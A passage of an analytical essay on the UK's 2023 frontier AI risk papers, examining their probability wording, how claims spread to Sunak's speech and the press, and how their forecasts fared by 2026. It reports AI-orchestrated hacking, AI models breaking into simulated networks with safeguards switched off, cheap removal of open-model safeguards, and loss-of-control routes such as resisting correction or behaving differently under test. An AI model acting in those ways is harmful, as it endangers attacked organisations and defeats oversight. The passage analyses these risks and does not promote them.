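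GO-Science probably used "highly unlikely" in its everyday sense. Paragraph 87 is part of the full discussion, which the summary seems to condense. The two passages agree in everyday English, since people in Kucharski's quiz gave "highly unlikely" and "remote chance" the same median of 5%. GO-Science was also reporting other people's views, and it did not say it had asked them to use the yardstick. An expert who called the risk highly unlikely in a workshop may have had 1% in mind, or no number. Official scales also differ on the phrase, and Teigen shows that NATO, which includes the UK, uses it for anything *below* 10%.

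Annex A's reference list also suggests that 10% would have been a strange figure for the sceptics. In the title of one listed article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell asks whether half of all AI researchers really see a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity. In that debate, 10% was the alarming number, but under the yardstick it would be the lowest estimate of the people who were supposed to be unconcerned.

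There is a case for the literal reading, because GO-Science printed the yardstick and used its terms elsewhere in Annex A. For example, it wrote that it was "almost certain" that frontier models would become more capable over the next few years if developers still had the necessary resources. It didn't tell readers to apply the yardstick only to some sentences, so someone who quotes 10–20% is following the document's own definitions.

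But even on that reading, it isn't clear what the 10–20% probability refers to. The experts might have meant the chance of an existential threat overall, or only the chance if AI is already misaligned, misused or poorly controlled. If there were a 20% chance of AI getting into that state, and then a 15% chance that it would pose an existential threat, the overall chance would be 3% (0.20 × 0.15), which is a "remote chance". GO-Science also gave no date, and a 10% risk by 2030 would be far more urgent than a 10% risk over several centuries.

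It is safest to report that many of the experts thought an existential threat very improbable and that GO-Science did not put a number on it. "Many" does not specify how many experts disagreed, or by how much. If GO-Science had followed the research and put "(10–20%)" after the phrase, someone would probably have noticed the problem before publication.

### What "cannot be ruled out" can justify

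The other half of the sentence, "insufficient evidence to rule out", is even less informative about probability, because it is true of both a 60% risk and a one-in-a-million risk. Teigen lists "it cannot be ruled out" among phrases that are too indeterminate to be useful.

Almost any claim about a future technology meets this standard. For example, there is also insufficient evidence to rule out that AI will save humanity from extinction, perhaps by helping to stop a pandemic. Both statements are true, but a minister cannot use them to judge whether AI makes extinction more or less likely.

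GO-Science did not rule out an existential threat from AI, mostly because nobody in 2023 had a test that could show it was very improbable, as a clear X-ray can for a serious break in an arm. GO-Science acknowledged in paragraph 92 that there were no universally agreed ways to measure the most dangerous characteristics, such as the ability to evade human control. Researchers can do more with a narrower question, such as whether a particular model can copy itself to another computer or avoid being shut down, because an experiment can provide evidence against it.

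The phrase can still influence readers, because it directs attention to the possibility that something will happen. In an experiment Teigen describes, people advised a patient on a new migraine treatment. Nearly everyone recommended it when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when they read that this was "quite uncertain", although people take both phrases to mean a chance of about 30–35%. GO-Science used both a phrase that directs attention towards catastrophe and one, "highly unlikely", that directs attention away from it. If a journalist quotes only one of them, readers will get a very different impression depending on which it is.

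The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises staff who could not reach a conclusion to say so clearly, explain briefly why, and avoid wording that suggests they did. GO-Science could have taken this plainer approach by writing that experts disagreed about whether AI might threaten humanity's survival, and that nobody yet had a test that could settle the matter.

Even so, an open question can be worth researching when the stakes are large enough. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing human extinction, and that a £100 million research programme would remove a hundredth of that risk. The chance of extinction would fall by one in 100,000. With eight billion people alive, the programme would save 80,000 lives on average, at a cost of £1,250 each. Someone who thinks the risk is very small might therefore still want to pay for research.

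The same calculation shows why "cannot be ruled out" alone doesn't justify funding research into a risk. If the risk were one in a trillion, the programme would save less than a ten-thousandth of a life on average. A government that funded research into every disaster it could not rule out would soon run out of money, so it needs some positive reason to think a particular risk is worth studying.

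In Annex A, GO-Science described three ways a catastrophe might happen: an AI system harms people in pursuing its goals and resists correction, several vital systems come to depend on one company's model and fail together, or people hand over so much control that they cannot take it back. It also listed abilities that would make these outcomes more likely, including self-improvement and behaving differently during testing. The annex gives no probability for these outcomes, but it gives researchers something to look for, which a purely imaginary danger would not.

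These reasons are strong enough to support DSIT's case for more research, which could produce the missing tests and is easy to stop if it finds nothing. They are a much weaker basis for measures that sacrifice a lot and are hard to reverse, such as a long ban on new models. For those, a government would need at least a rough idea of the probability, and would have to weigh the benefits it was giving up. Even research can do harm if it draws people away from other problems. GO-Science itself warned that it would be "inefficient" to focus on unpredictable future risks and neglect clear near-term ones.

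## How claims moved between the papers, the Prime Minister and the press

Some sentences are nearly identical in different papers, so the writers must have copied them from one another or from a common draft. A claim that appears in two of the papers is therefore often no better supported than if it appeared in only one.

### Sentences in more than one paper

The clearest link between the UK government's main paper and its Annex B is footnote 192. DSIT opened the main paper's pages on misuse by writing that frontier AI would "almost certainly continue to lower the barriers to entry for less sophisticated threat actors", and cited Annex B. But the sentence in Annex B is about *generative* AI, and it specifies that these actors would be attempting attacks that had previously been beyond them.

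The change of term matters because generative AI includes tools, such as voice cloners, that are too specialised to count as frontier AI. Annex B also linked wider access with open-source models, most of which lagged behind the best commercial ones. A fraudster who uses a free, slightly outdated model fits Annex B's forecast but is not using frontier AI as DSIT defined it. The forecast may well be true of frontier AI too, but Annex B does not establish that.

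DSIT used the claim again in its pages on loss of control, writing that frontier AI "is already lowering the barrier for threat actors" to help show how an AI system might gain power by hacking. This turned a forecast about unskilled people with easily available tools into a statement of fact. The word "continue" in Annex B does imply that the barriers were already falling, but DSIT had written a few pages earlier that current models gave attackers only limited help.

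Other passages match without any reference to the other paper.

| Shared wording | Where it appears | Source DSIT gave |
|---|---|---|
| "almost certainly continue to lower the barriers to entry" | Main paper, Annex B | Annex B |
| "faster paced, more effective and larger scale cyber intrusion" | Main paper, Annex B | None |
| "hyper-targeted content with unprecedented scale and sophistication" | Main paper, Annex B | An article, *How AI will transform the 2024 elections* |
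| "hijacking model output ('prompt injection')" | Main paper, Annex B | A paper on prompt injection |
| "Authentication solutions (e.g. 'watermarking') are under development" | Main paper, Annex B | A paper on watermarks |
| "given or gain some control over systems with significant impacts" | Main paper, Annex A | None |

In the main paper's sentence on cyber intrusion, DSIT replaced "generative AI" with "AI systems" and added that "potentially anyone" could use them, a phrase found elsewhere in Annex B. It left out the reassuring part that comes next in Annex B, which said that experiments in finding security flaws and avoiding detection were much less mature, and that AI was unlikely to automate hacking fully by 2025. DSIT wrote instead that future systems "may" carry out their own attacks, and gave no date or probability.

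The sentence on hyper-targeted content shows how little a reader can infer from Annex B's list of sources. DSIT supported the same words with a public article about elections, so the claim did not need intelligence, though someone who read it in Annex B, where it has no footnote, might suppose that secret intelligence lay behind it. The article may have inspired the sentence, or DSIT may have taken the sentence from Annex B and then looked for something to cite.

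Annex B calls watermarks (hidden signals that mark content as made by AI) "currently unreliable". DSIT wrote, more mildly, that they "should not be considered fully reliable yet", and cited research on how people can evade them.

In paragraph 81 of the UK government's Annex A, GO-Science also cited Annex B, listing it among "high-quality reports" on current risks. The two annexes came out together, so nobody outside government could have disputed that description beforehand. (The reference numbers on the web page are off by one at this point, so a reader who looks up number 95 finds a report from the Alan Turing Institute instead.) DSIT and GO-Science therefore both referred readers to Annex B, which has no footnotes pointing to further sources.

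### Whether agreement counts as confirmation

Two sources that agree are much stronger evidence than one, but only if they reached their conclusions independently. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each source is right four times out of five. If one source supports the claim, the probability that it is true rises to 80%. Support from a second, independent source raises the probability to about 94% (0.64 ÷ 0.68), but it stays at 80% if the second source copied the first.

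The sentences the papers share are much closer to copying than to independent agreement. DSIT cites only Annex B for the sentence about lower barriers, so its citation adds no evidence for that claim.

The papers also had people in common. John McDermid reviewed the main paper and contributed to Annex A, as did officials from DSIT. GO-Science thanked officials from GCHQ, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency. These are some of the bodies most likely to have assessed hackers and criminals for Annex B, although the government has not said whose assessments it used. If these bodies were involved in both annexes, the same officials' opinions may appear twice, once as expert engagement and once as intelligence.

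DSIT and GO-Science also drew on many of the same sources, so it isn't surprising that they described the debate in similar ways. Both cited the article by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna for the sceptical view of catastrophic risk and the 2023 statement on extinction for the worried view.

Sharing text between the three papers avoided confusing people at the summit with different words for the same judgement, and it saved busy officials from rewriting sentences that colleagues had already agreed. It made the papers consistent, but not necessarily correct.

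The papers' agreement is stronger evidence for some claims than for others. Both annexes forecast that open-source models would improve but stay behind those of the leading companies. GO-Science also gave its experts' reasons, which support the forecast whether or not they influenced Annex B.

Outsiders could also add support. Joseph Jarnecki, who researches cyber threats at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, commented on phishing in the BBC's *AI could worsen cyber-threats, report warns*. He said criminals had found it hard to imitate the tone of official letters, and that AI could help them do it. This is one person's opinion, but he gave a reason that readers can assess.

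### How the whole package came to look like intelligence

In its press release, the UK government treated the three papers as a single report and wrote three times that this report drew on sources including intelligence assessments. It listed the three parts only further down, where it used that description for just one of them, Annex B. The description was accurate for the package as a whole, but it could lead readers to think that all three papers drew on intelligence.

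The IET, a professional body for engineers, reported that the government had drawn on intelligence assessments, among other sources, to evaluate risks "including societal harms, misuse and loss of control". Those are the main paper's three headings. Annex B's list of the most significant risks omits loss of control, so the government had published no intelligence judgement on that risk.

Sunak also did not distinguish between the papers. After telling his audience that they included an assessment by the intelligence communities, he said that "these reports provide a stark warning". He then listed dangers ranging from chemical weapons to the loss of human control, without saying which paper each came from.

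Journalists had to cover three papers and a speech on the same day, and their accounts of who had written what varied widely. The Hindu reported in *Rishi Sunak calls for joint global stand on AI safety* that the intelligence agencies had produced the papers. Just Food, a food industry news site, reported that the government had used "declassified information from intelligence agencies". Annex B mentions intelligence assessments but not declassification.

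The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) attributed Annex B's forecasts about crime and terrorism to GO-Science. It also reported, in a single sentence, that GO-Science's documents drew on UK intelligence and did not rule out a threat to humanity's future. Annex B did use intelligence, but GO-Science is not its credited author. The statement about humanity's future comes from Annex A, which GO-Science based on expert opinion and desk research.

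City AM's *No10* attributed the events of a fictional scenario to "researchers, including UK intelligence experts". The attribution has some basis, since GCHQ officials contributed to Annex A. But a reader would naturally think that the intelligence experts had found evidence of a plot, when at most they had helped to write the scenario, which is set in 2030.

These mistakes mostly made the claims seem better supported than they were. This was most true of the claims about loss of control, which had the weakest evidence but seemed to have the backing of intelligence agencies that had published nothing on the subject.

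### Biological and chemical weapons

In the UK government's main paper, DSIT judged that current AI systems had a limited impact on biological and chemical risks. According to Annex B, AI could help violent groups gather knowledge, but they would still need components, equipment and practical skill. GO-Science mentioned bioweapons in a fictional scenario set in 2030.

Sunak said that if governments got this wrong, AI could "make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons". He kept the word "could" and added a condition, so he did not claim that AI was already helping anyone. But he spoke of building a weapon rather than assembling knowledge. Annex B expected most of the remaining obstacles at the building stage, and Sunak did not mention any of them.

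The sentence is defensible, because knowledge is part of what a weapon-maker needs and AI that provides it makes the job easier, even if the job remains very hard. People also don't expect a speech to have footnotes. But Sunak included several qualifications about loss of control, and he could have added a short one here, such as "though serious obstacles remain".

Some newspapers made the claim more specific. Annex B lists "weapons development" among the things AI might help terrorists with. The Independent reported this as help with "bioweapons". Annex B's phrase also covers simple bombs, which are far easier to make than biological weapons.

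In its coverage of the scenarios, City AM reported that researchers had warned of "terrorist groups trying to develop bioweapons", quoting the story in *Unpredictable advanced AI*. It called the scenarios "plausible", told readers that they were not government policy, and included some hopeful details, such as shorter working hours. But after the opening, it mostly described fictional events as things that researchers warned "could" happen, which makes them sound like forecasts.

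City AM also mixed up two of the scenarios. Its account of the job-loss scenario included the phrase "unemployment crisis", which comes from *AI "Wild West"*, where new digital industries partly make up for the lost jobs and people are only starting to worry about a crisis.

The Independent reported that the government had suggested a "robot tax" might be necessary. GO-Science had only asked, at the end of its scenario about jobs, whether the tax system should respond to the large profits that some companies make from automation. The question was for policymakers in an imaginary future, and GO-Science did not answer it.

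The BBC covered weapons better. It included Annex B's main qualifications in only two sentences, reporting that companies' safeguards varied in effectiveness and that would-be attackers faced obstacles, which were falling and might fall faster with AI.

However, the BBC wrote that AI was "likely" to help create faster and larger cyberattacks by 2025, and The Independent also used "likely". The relevant sentence in Annex B gives no probability and states only that AI "can be used" for this. The journalists probably did not exaggerate here, because the government gave even higher probabilities to related forecasts, such as more frequent ransomware attacks. But "likely" officially means 55–75% in Annex B, so a reader who knew this would have wrongly thought that the government had given that probability.

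The claim about weapons also reached a database of reported AI incidents and hazards run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The AI-written summary in its entry, *UK Government Warns of Major AI Risks in Expert Report* (2023), refers to a "government-commissioned expert report" on risks that include bioweapons. The database classified this as an incident or hazard because a news article described credible potential harms. Someone who counts entries could therefore mistake publicity about the papers for further evidence of the danger they discuss.

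### Loss of control

A week before the papers were published, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that Sunak wanted governments at the summit to describe AI as a possible source of "catastrophic harm". He may have seen drafts by then, since GO-Science had finished its research in September, but the papers also gave public support to a message he was already promoting.

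In his speech, Sunak handled the claim about losing control of AI more carefully than the one about weapons. He said that humanity might lose control in "the most unlikely but extreme cases", through what people sometimes called superintelligence. He added that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", and that some experts thought it would never happen. This fairly describes the disagreement that DSIT reported.

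Sunak also argued that leaders should take the risk seriously because so many of the biggest AI developers had warned about it. He did not mention GO-Science's point about the companies' commercial incentives, although academics without a product to sell had signed the same statement on extinction as the developers.

The Prime Minister quoted in full the statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be given priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The Independent's headline put the extinction risk from AI "on same scale as" pandemics or nuclear war. But the statement is about priorities and doesn't compare the sizes of the risks. A government can reasonably give priority to two dangers even if one is a hundred times more likely than the other.

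News sites also varied in how they reported GO-Science's main qualification. BreakingNews.ie's *What are the benefits and risks of frontier AI* (2023) quoted it with a word missing.

| Version | Who doubted the threat | How unlikely they thought it |
|---|---|---|
| Annex A, summary | "Many experts" | "Highly unlikely" |
| Sunak | "Some experts" | It would never happen |
| City AM | Experts in GO-Science | "Highly unlikely" |
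| BreakingNews.ie | "Many experts" | "Unlikely" |
| The Independent | Nobody mentioned | No qualification |

The quotation omits the word "highly". On the government's yardstick, this would raise the probability from 10–20% to 25–35%, although GO-Science was probably not using the phrase in that sense.

City AM reported that Downing Street could not rule out an existential threat, "but" that experts in GO-Science maintained it was highly unlikely. This makes it sound as if the Prime Minister's office and the government's scientists disagreed. GO-Science wrote both statements, one after the other, and the second reports the opinion of many experts, not GO-Science's own conclusion.

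Some experts also overstated the claim. The Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, quoted Stuart Armstrong of the company Aligned AI in its *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*. He said the government had made the "bold claim" that AI might pursue its own goals and destroy humanity. DSIT had only described a possible route to catastrophe, which it called "hypothetical and hotly disputed". Armstrong added that his company was working on this problem. The company could therefore benefit if people took the danger seriously. DSIT had also cited one of his papers, on races between AI developers.

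The speech left very different impressions on the press. Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* for the Spectator, thought the nickname "Dr Doom" suited Sunak at certain points in the speech. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* began by reporting that AI risks were serious but nothing to lose sleep over. The text supported both impressions, because Sunak raised the possibility of human extinction and then told people not to worry about it yet.

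### How experts responded

GO-Science had listed one critic, Lionel Tarassenko, a professor of electrical engineering at Oxford, as a contributor to Annex A. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), he said extrapolation was so inexact that its results were often no better than random. He therefore doubted there was much to gain from thinking about long-term risks without supporting data. He wanted independent researchers to study failures that had already happened, such as the dangerous behaviour of driverless taxis in San Francisco.

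GO-Science had already accepted part of this argument. In Annex A, it called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" and stressed that its scenarios were not predictions. It also expected work on today's risks to be good preparation for some future ones, which is close to what Tarassenko recommended. His objection applies more strongly to DSIT, which used past growth in computing power and investment to argue that progress would continue for several years.

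But data on present failures has limits. Researchers can learn from driverless taxis how a car misreads a road, but probably not what a much more capable model would do if someone asked it to help make a virus. Governments that wait for data on a new kind of disaster may not get it until the disaster has happened. Laboratory tests of dangerous abilities are a better answer to Tarassenko than scenarios, because they provide evidence before anyone is hurt.

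His comments also show that GO-Science's disclaimer about its contributors mattered. The many distinguished people listed did not necessarily agree with the paper, or even with its approach.

Matthias Holweg, a professor at Oxford's business school, called fears about existential risk misplaced. He said AI was several stages of development away from going out of control and had no credible path to becoming sentient. DSIT agreed that current systems could not escape human control, but its argument did not depend on sentience, because a program could have both the disposition and the ability to reduce human control without being sentient.

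Holweg was more worried about AI systems that decide who gets access to services such as finance and education. DSIT had covered much of this, warning of biased decisions in recruitment, lending and healthcare.

Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute was "relieved" that the papers paid more attention to known, near-term harms than he had expected. He called the lack of attention to AI's environmental impact "a huge oversight". He was largely right, since GO-Science mentioned energy use and environmental effects only in passing and named energy as a subject that needed more work.

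Mittelstadt also rejected Sunak's argument that governments could not yet write good laws for a technology they did not fully understand. He pointed out that researchers had already done a great deal to explain AI and reduce its risks, and that Europe had adopted rules for automated data processing in 1995. The main paper partly supports both men. In it, DSIT described developers' understanding of their models as poor but also cited years of research on bias.

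Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, objected to the influence of technology executives. She said that serious researchers, many of them women, had warned about AI for years, and that Sunak became interested only when powerful men with ties to the industry spoke up. Company staff made up a large share of Annex A's contributors, which gives her objection some support. But DSIT had also cited many of the researchers who study present harms.

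The Institute for Government, a British think tank, was more favourable. Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, argued that Covid had shown Sunak was right to pay attention to unlikely risks with very serious consequences. But he thought the government had neglected the need to make the economy and society more resilient, and asked whether Britain could lead an international policy before it had settled its own. He also noted that the main paper's "overarching risk" was a loss of trust in AI, which fits Sunak's enthusiasm for the technology better than it fits his warnings about extinction.

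### The dispute over present harms

The most common complaint was that speculative dangers were drawing attention away from harms that AI was already causing. Computer Weekly reported on a panel at the Royal Society on 25 October, the day before Sunak spoke there. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, another contributor to Annex A, said that a focus on frontier AI reduced the debate to "a small basket of speculative risks". He wanted the government to prioritise competition so that a few companies would not dominate AI as they had search engines and social media. Stability AI competed with the leading companies and stood to gain from such a policy, but economists without that interest shared his concern.

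Gina Neff, who directed a technology research centre at Cambridge, said questions about economic power were not on the summit's agenda. Sabhanaz Rashid Diya of the Tech Global Institute and Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch were among those calling for better protection for the workers who label training data. After the speech, Andrew Pakes of the trade union Prospect criticised the exclusion of workers and unions from the summit.

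Most of these criticisms are about the summit and the government's priorities. They apply less well to the main paper, in which DSIT discussed societal harms before misuse and loss of control. It gave societal harms 40 footnotes, compared with 56 for misuse and 32 for loss of control. Footnotes are a rough measure of attention, but these do not suggest that DSIT ignored present harms. It cited the case of a man who killed himself after a chatbot reportedly encouraged him, and a survey in which 30% of British adult internet users were unsure whether online information was true or did not consider the question. It also discussed the concentration of market power, Brooks's main concern.

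Annex B includes fraud, child sexual abuse images and discrimination. GO-Science mostly left present harms to other publications, but called the importance of reducing them "very substantial".

The critics did identify real gaps. DSIT's discussion of jobs is about which workers AI might replace, and its pages on risk do not discuss the conditions of the people who label data. DSIT also did not suggest a role for unions. A government can easily cover a harm in a discussion paper, so the critics could fairly reply that money and political attention matter more. Computer Weekly noted that the £100 million taskforce Sunak had praised focused on threats to public safety and global security.

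The speech probably did more than the papers to create the impression that the government had overlooked everyday harms. When Sunak listed the dangers behind his "stark warning", he included fraud and child sexual abuse but not bias or job losses. He mentioned bias only later, as one of the things a new AI Safety Institute would examine.

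## How the forecasts turned out

Readers can check a forecast only if it specifies an event, a date and a probability. The government came close to this in Annex B when it forecast that open-source models were highly unlikely (a 10–20% chance) to overtake the leading commercial ones by 2025. The event and probability are fairly clear, but "by 2025" could mean before the year started or before it ended.

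The UK government used three phrases for the time limit on its forecasts, "by 2025", "to 2025" and "over the next 18 months" (to about April 2025). In the summary, it forecast that AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones "by 2025", but in paragraph 8 it applied the same forecast to "the next 18 months".

The end of 2025 is the fairest date for checking the forecasts because it is the latest their wording allows. The easiest forecasts to check are mostly about things the government did not expect to happen, so any of these that held until December 2025 had also held in April. Events in 2026 fall outside the forecasts, but they show how long the government's judgements remained accurate.

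### Annex B at the end of 2025

| Forecast in Annex B | Official probability | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress slows | Unlikely (25–35%) | It did not slow |
| Open-source models overtake the leading commercial ones | Highly unlikely (10–20%) | They were still months behind |
| AI fully automates hacking | Unlikely (25–35%) | Not fully, but AI did most of the work in one campaign |
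| Better and larger language models appear | Almost certain (95–100%) | Better ones did; companies often keep the size secret |
| Physical supply chains still hold back sophisticated attacks | Almost certain (95–100%) | Probably true, with little public evidence |
| Less skilled attackers carry out attacks that were beyond them | Almost certain (95–100%) | Plausible, but with no baseline for comparison |
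| Criminals adopt AI at the same pace as everyone else | Highly likely (80–90%) | No clear measure |
| AI makes fraud and similar crimes more frequent and sophisticated | Highly likely (80–90%) | Hard to separate from other causes |
| AI speeds up related fields such as biotechnology | Realistic possibility (40–50%) | Early signs in biotechnology |
| Criminals use AI to create novel malware | "Less likely", no range | No clear test |
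| Synthetic media make up a large share of online content by 2026 | "Could", no range | No clear test |

The best evidence on the technical forecasts comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It has tested more than 30 leading models. AISI is part of DSIT, the department that wrote the main paper, so it is not a neutral judge of the government's record. However, it reports test results and did not set out to defend the 2023 forecasts.

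Progress did not slow on the AI Security Institute's tests. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best models of late 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour. By mid-2025, the best models succeeded more than 40% of the time. The length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. The government never defined "pace", so someone could argue that progress slowed by another measure, such as how much models improved ordinary office work.

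#### Open-source models

The forecast about open-source models was also right. Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by counting the months until an open model matches a leading closed model, which people can use only through its developer.

| What the researchers measured | Period | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, coding, languages and reasoning | Late 2025 | 4 months |
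| Length of task a model can complete | Late 2025 | At most 8 months |
| AISI's cyber tests | Open models released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI's cyber tests | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |

The figures for late 2025 come from an analysis by the AI Security Institute (AISI) of data from two outside groups, Artificial Analysis and METR. AISI suggested that open models, whose parameters anyone can download, might do better on the Artificial Analysis tests because their developers had concentrated on well-known benchmarks, or because open models struggle more with long tasks. The cyber figures come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

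The forecast does not remove the concern about misuse, which depends more on how much an open model can do than on whether a closed model can do better. If open models are six months behind, anyone can download a model about as good as the best commercial one of six months earlier. By late 2025, such a model was far better than GPT-4. AISI found that people could cheaply remove an open model's safeguards. The developer also cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

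#### Automated hacking

The government was right that AI would not fully automate hacking by 2025, although AI came close by the end of that year. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who used the company's Claude model against about thirty organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. AI did 80–90% of the work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

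Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing login details or presenting public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. AISI's tests at the time also suggested that models struggled to carry out full attacks on their own. AISI put models in a cyber range, a simulated network that they must attack in stages. It looked at the first three of nine stages and found that models increasingly completed the easiest but rarely completed the other two.

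So the attack was not fully automated. But an attack in which people make five decisions and software does nearly everything else is much closer to full automation than most readers of Annex B would have expected from "unlikely". Anthropic's account is limited because the company can see only what people do with its own model, and it did not explain in its announcement how it had calculated the 80–90% figure.

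Anthropic attributed the AI hacking campaign, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Annex B did not include foreign states among its threat actors, so the government's forecasts did not cover this kind of attacker.

#### Forecasts that nobody can score

The government thought criminals would be "less likely" to succeed in creating novel malware, but did not say less likely than what. It probably meant less likely than to succeed at fraud. To test that, someone would have to define "novel" and count criminals' failed attempts as well as their successes. The espionage campaign doesn't show whether the forecast was right, because the code Claude wrote to exploit security flaws was not necessarily a new kind of malware, and state-sponsored spies are not the criminals the government had in mind.

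The forecast that physical supply chains would "remain" an obstacle to terrorists is probably correct, but it is also very safe, because it would hold even if the obstacle became half as difficult to overcome. Tests of AI models measure what the models know and can plan, so they cannot show whether a violent group could buy the right equipment without attracting attention.

In its forecast about synthetic media, the government did not define a "large proportion" of online content or explain how to count it. The proportion could be very different for web pages, hours of video and the posts that people see. A checkable version would have been: "It is likely that AI will write more than half of new English-language news articles by January 2026."

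The government's deeper worry was that fake content would mislead people and damage trust. AISI studied a related question by comparing people who researched political issues with a chatbot to people who searched the internet themselves. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to almost exactly the same extent. However, AISI noted that other studies had found otherwise, and the experiment did not test the effect of coming across a deepfake by chance. AISI also found that larger models were better at changing people's political opinions, and that the methods that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate.

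The forecast about related technologies had the most cautious probability in the table, at 40–50%. AISI reported that AI might cut the time needed to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from weeks to days. But models still struggled to do the whole job themselves, and faster design is only one part of biotechnology. Counting the forecast as a success would be generous, though with a probability so close to even, being wrong would have counted little against the government.

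### A score for three forecasts

The Brier score is a common way to grade probability forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete certainty about something false scores 1. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

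Only three forecasts in Annex B have a probability, a fairly clear event and good public evidence about the outcome. Their scores, using the middle of each official range, are:

| Event | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress slows | 0.30 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Open-source models overtake commercial ones | 0.15 | 0 | 0.0225 |
| AI fully automates hacking | 0.30 | 0 | 0.09 |
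| Average | | | 0.0675 |

The average would be between 0.045 and 0.095 if the government meant the lower or upper ends of the ranges. All of these averages are much better than 0.25. Adding the supply chain forecast, at 97.5%, would improve the average to about 0.05, but this would give the government credit for a forecast that outsiders have not been able to test.

Three forecasts are far too few to show that the government is good at forecasting. If its probabilities were exactly right and the three events were independent, the chance that none of them would happen was 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.70, or about 42%. If each event had instead had a 50% chance of happening, the chance would have been 12.5%. The result is therefore only about three times as likely under the government's probabilities as it would be if every probability were 50%.

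The average score also depends heavily on how a judge interprets "fully" in one disputed outcome. If the judge decided that the espionage campaign counted as full automation, the hacking forecast would score 0.49 and the average would rise to 0.20, even though the government's forecasting skill would be no different.

The score does not show whether the government was too cautious, either. A forecaster who gave each event a 5% chance would have scored 0.0025. That forecaster might have understood AI better than the government did, or might have been overconfident and lucky. Telling the difference would take dozens of similar forecasts.

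### How long the judgements lasted

The hacking forecast became outdated fastest. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete *The Last Ones*, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimated it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) then built harder networks. According to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models broke into the hardest network, *Zero Energy*, in every completed run, without human help. *Zero Energy* has stronger security than *The Last Ones*, and the models had to find their own way in because AISI had not planted one. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

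GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, with an estimated computing cost of $50. But the simulated company had no security team watching for intruders, a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that would normally make the model refuse. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that the NCSC still took the result seriously and told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

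These results do not prove that AI can hack a well-defended company by itself. Irregular, a security testing company, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cyber risk. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal, which is close to a definition of fully automated hacking. As in Annex A, "cannot rule out" does not indicate how likely this is.

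To support its 2023 forecast, the government wrote that experiments in finding security flaws and evading detection were much less mature than those in phishing or copying malware. By 2026, this was still true of evading detection but not of finding flaws. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on Irregular's individual tests of finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for the older model. Evasion matters more against a real company than in AISI's simulation, where nobody was trying to detect the attacker.

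The forecast about open-source models held up for longer. In mid-2026, the most capable models in AISI's cyber tests were still closed. GLM-5.2, the best open model, came out in June and performed about as well on short tasks as closed models released in February. In *The Last Ones*, it got as far as a closed model released the previous November. A full attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and roughly $85 with that closed model.

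AISI warned that this did not show whether open models would soon match the large improvements it had seen in closed models that April. If open models caught up after the same delay as before, defenders would have less than a year from when a closed model first had a dangerous ability until anybody could run an open model with that ability and no safeguards.

### Was AI more useful than a search engine?

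In the main paper, DSIT acknowledged that studies had not yet shown whether AI gave people more help with dangerous biology than a web search would. Researchers have since made that comparison and found different results for planning an experiment than for carrying it out.

AISI studied the planning by asking people without a scientific background to write instructions for recovering a virus in a laboratory. The odds of writing a feasible set were 4.7 times as high for those with a leading AI model as for those with only the internet. The success rate was less than 4.7 times as high. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, those odds would mean a success rate of about 54% with AI.

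Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helped people do the work by hand. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work, without human guidance, on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a kind that scientists use in gene therapy. The models ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests.

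The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

| Measure | Internet and AI | Internet only |
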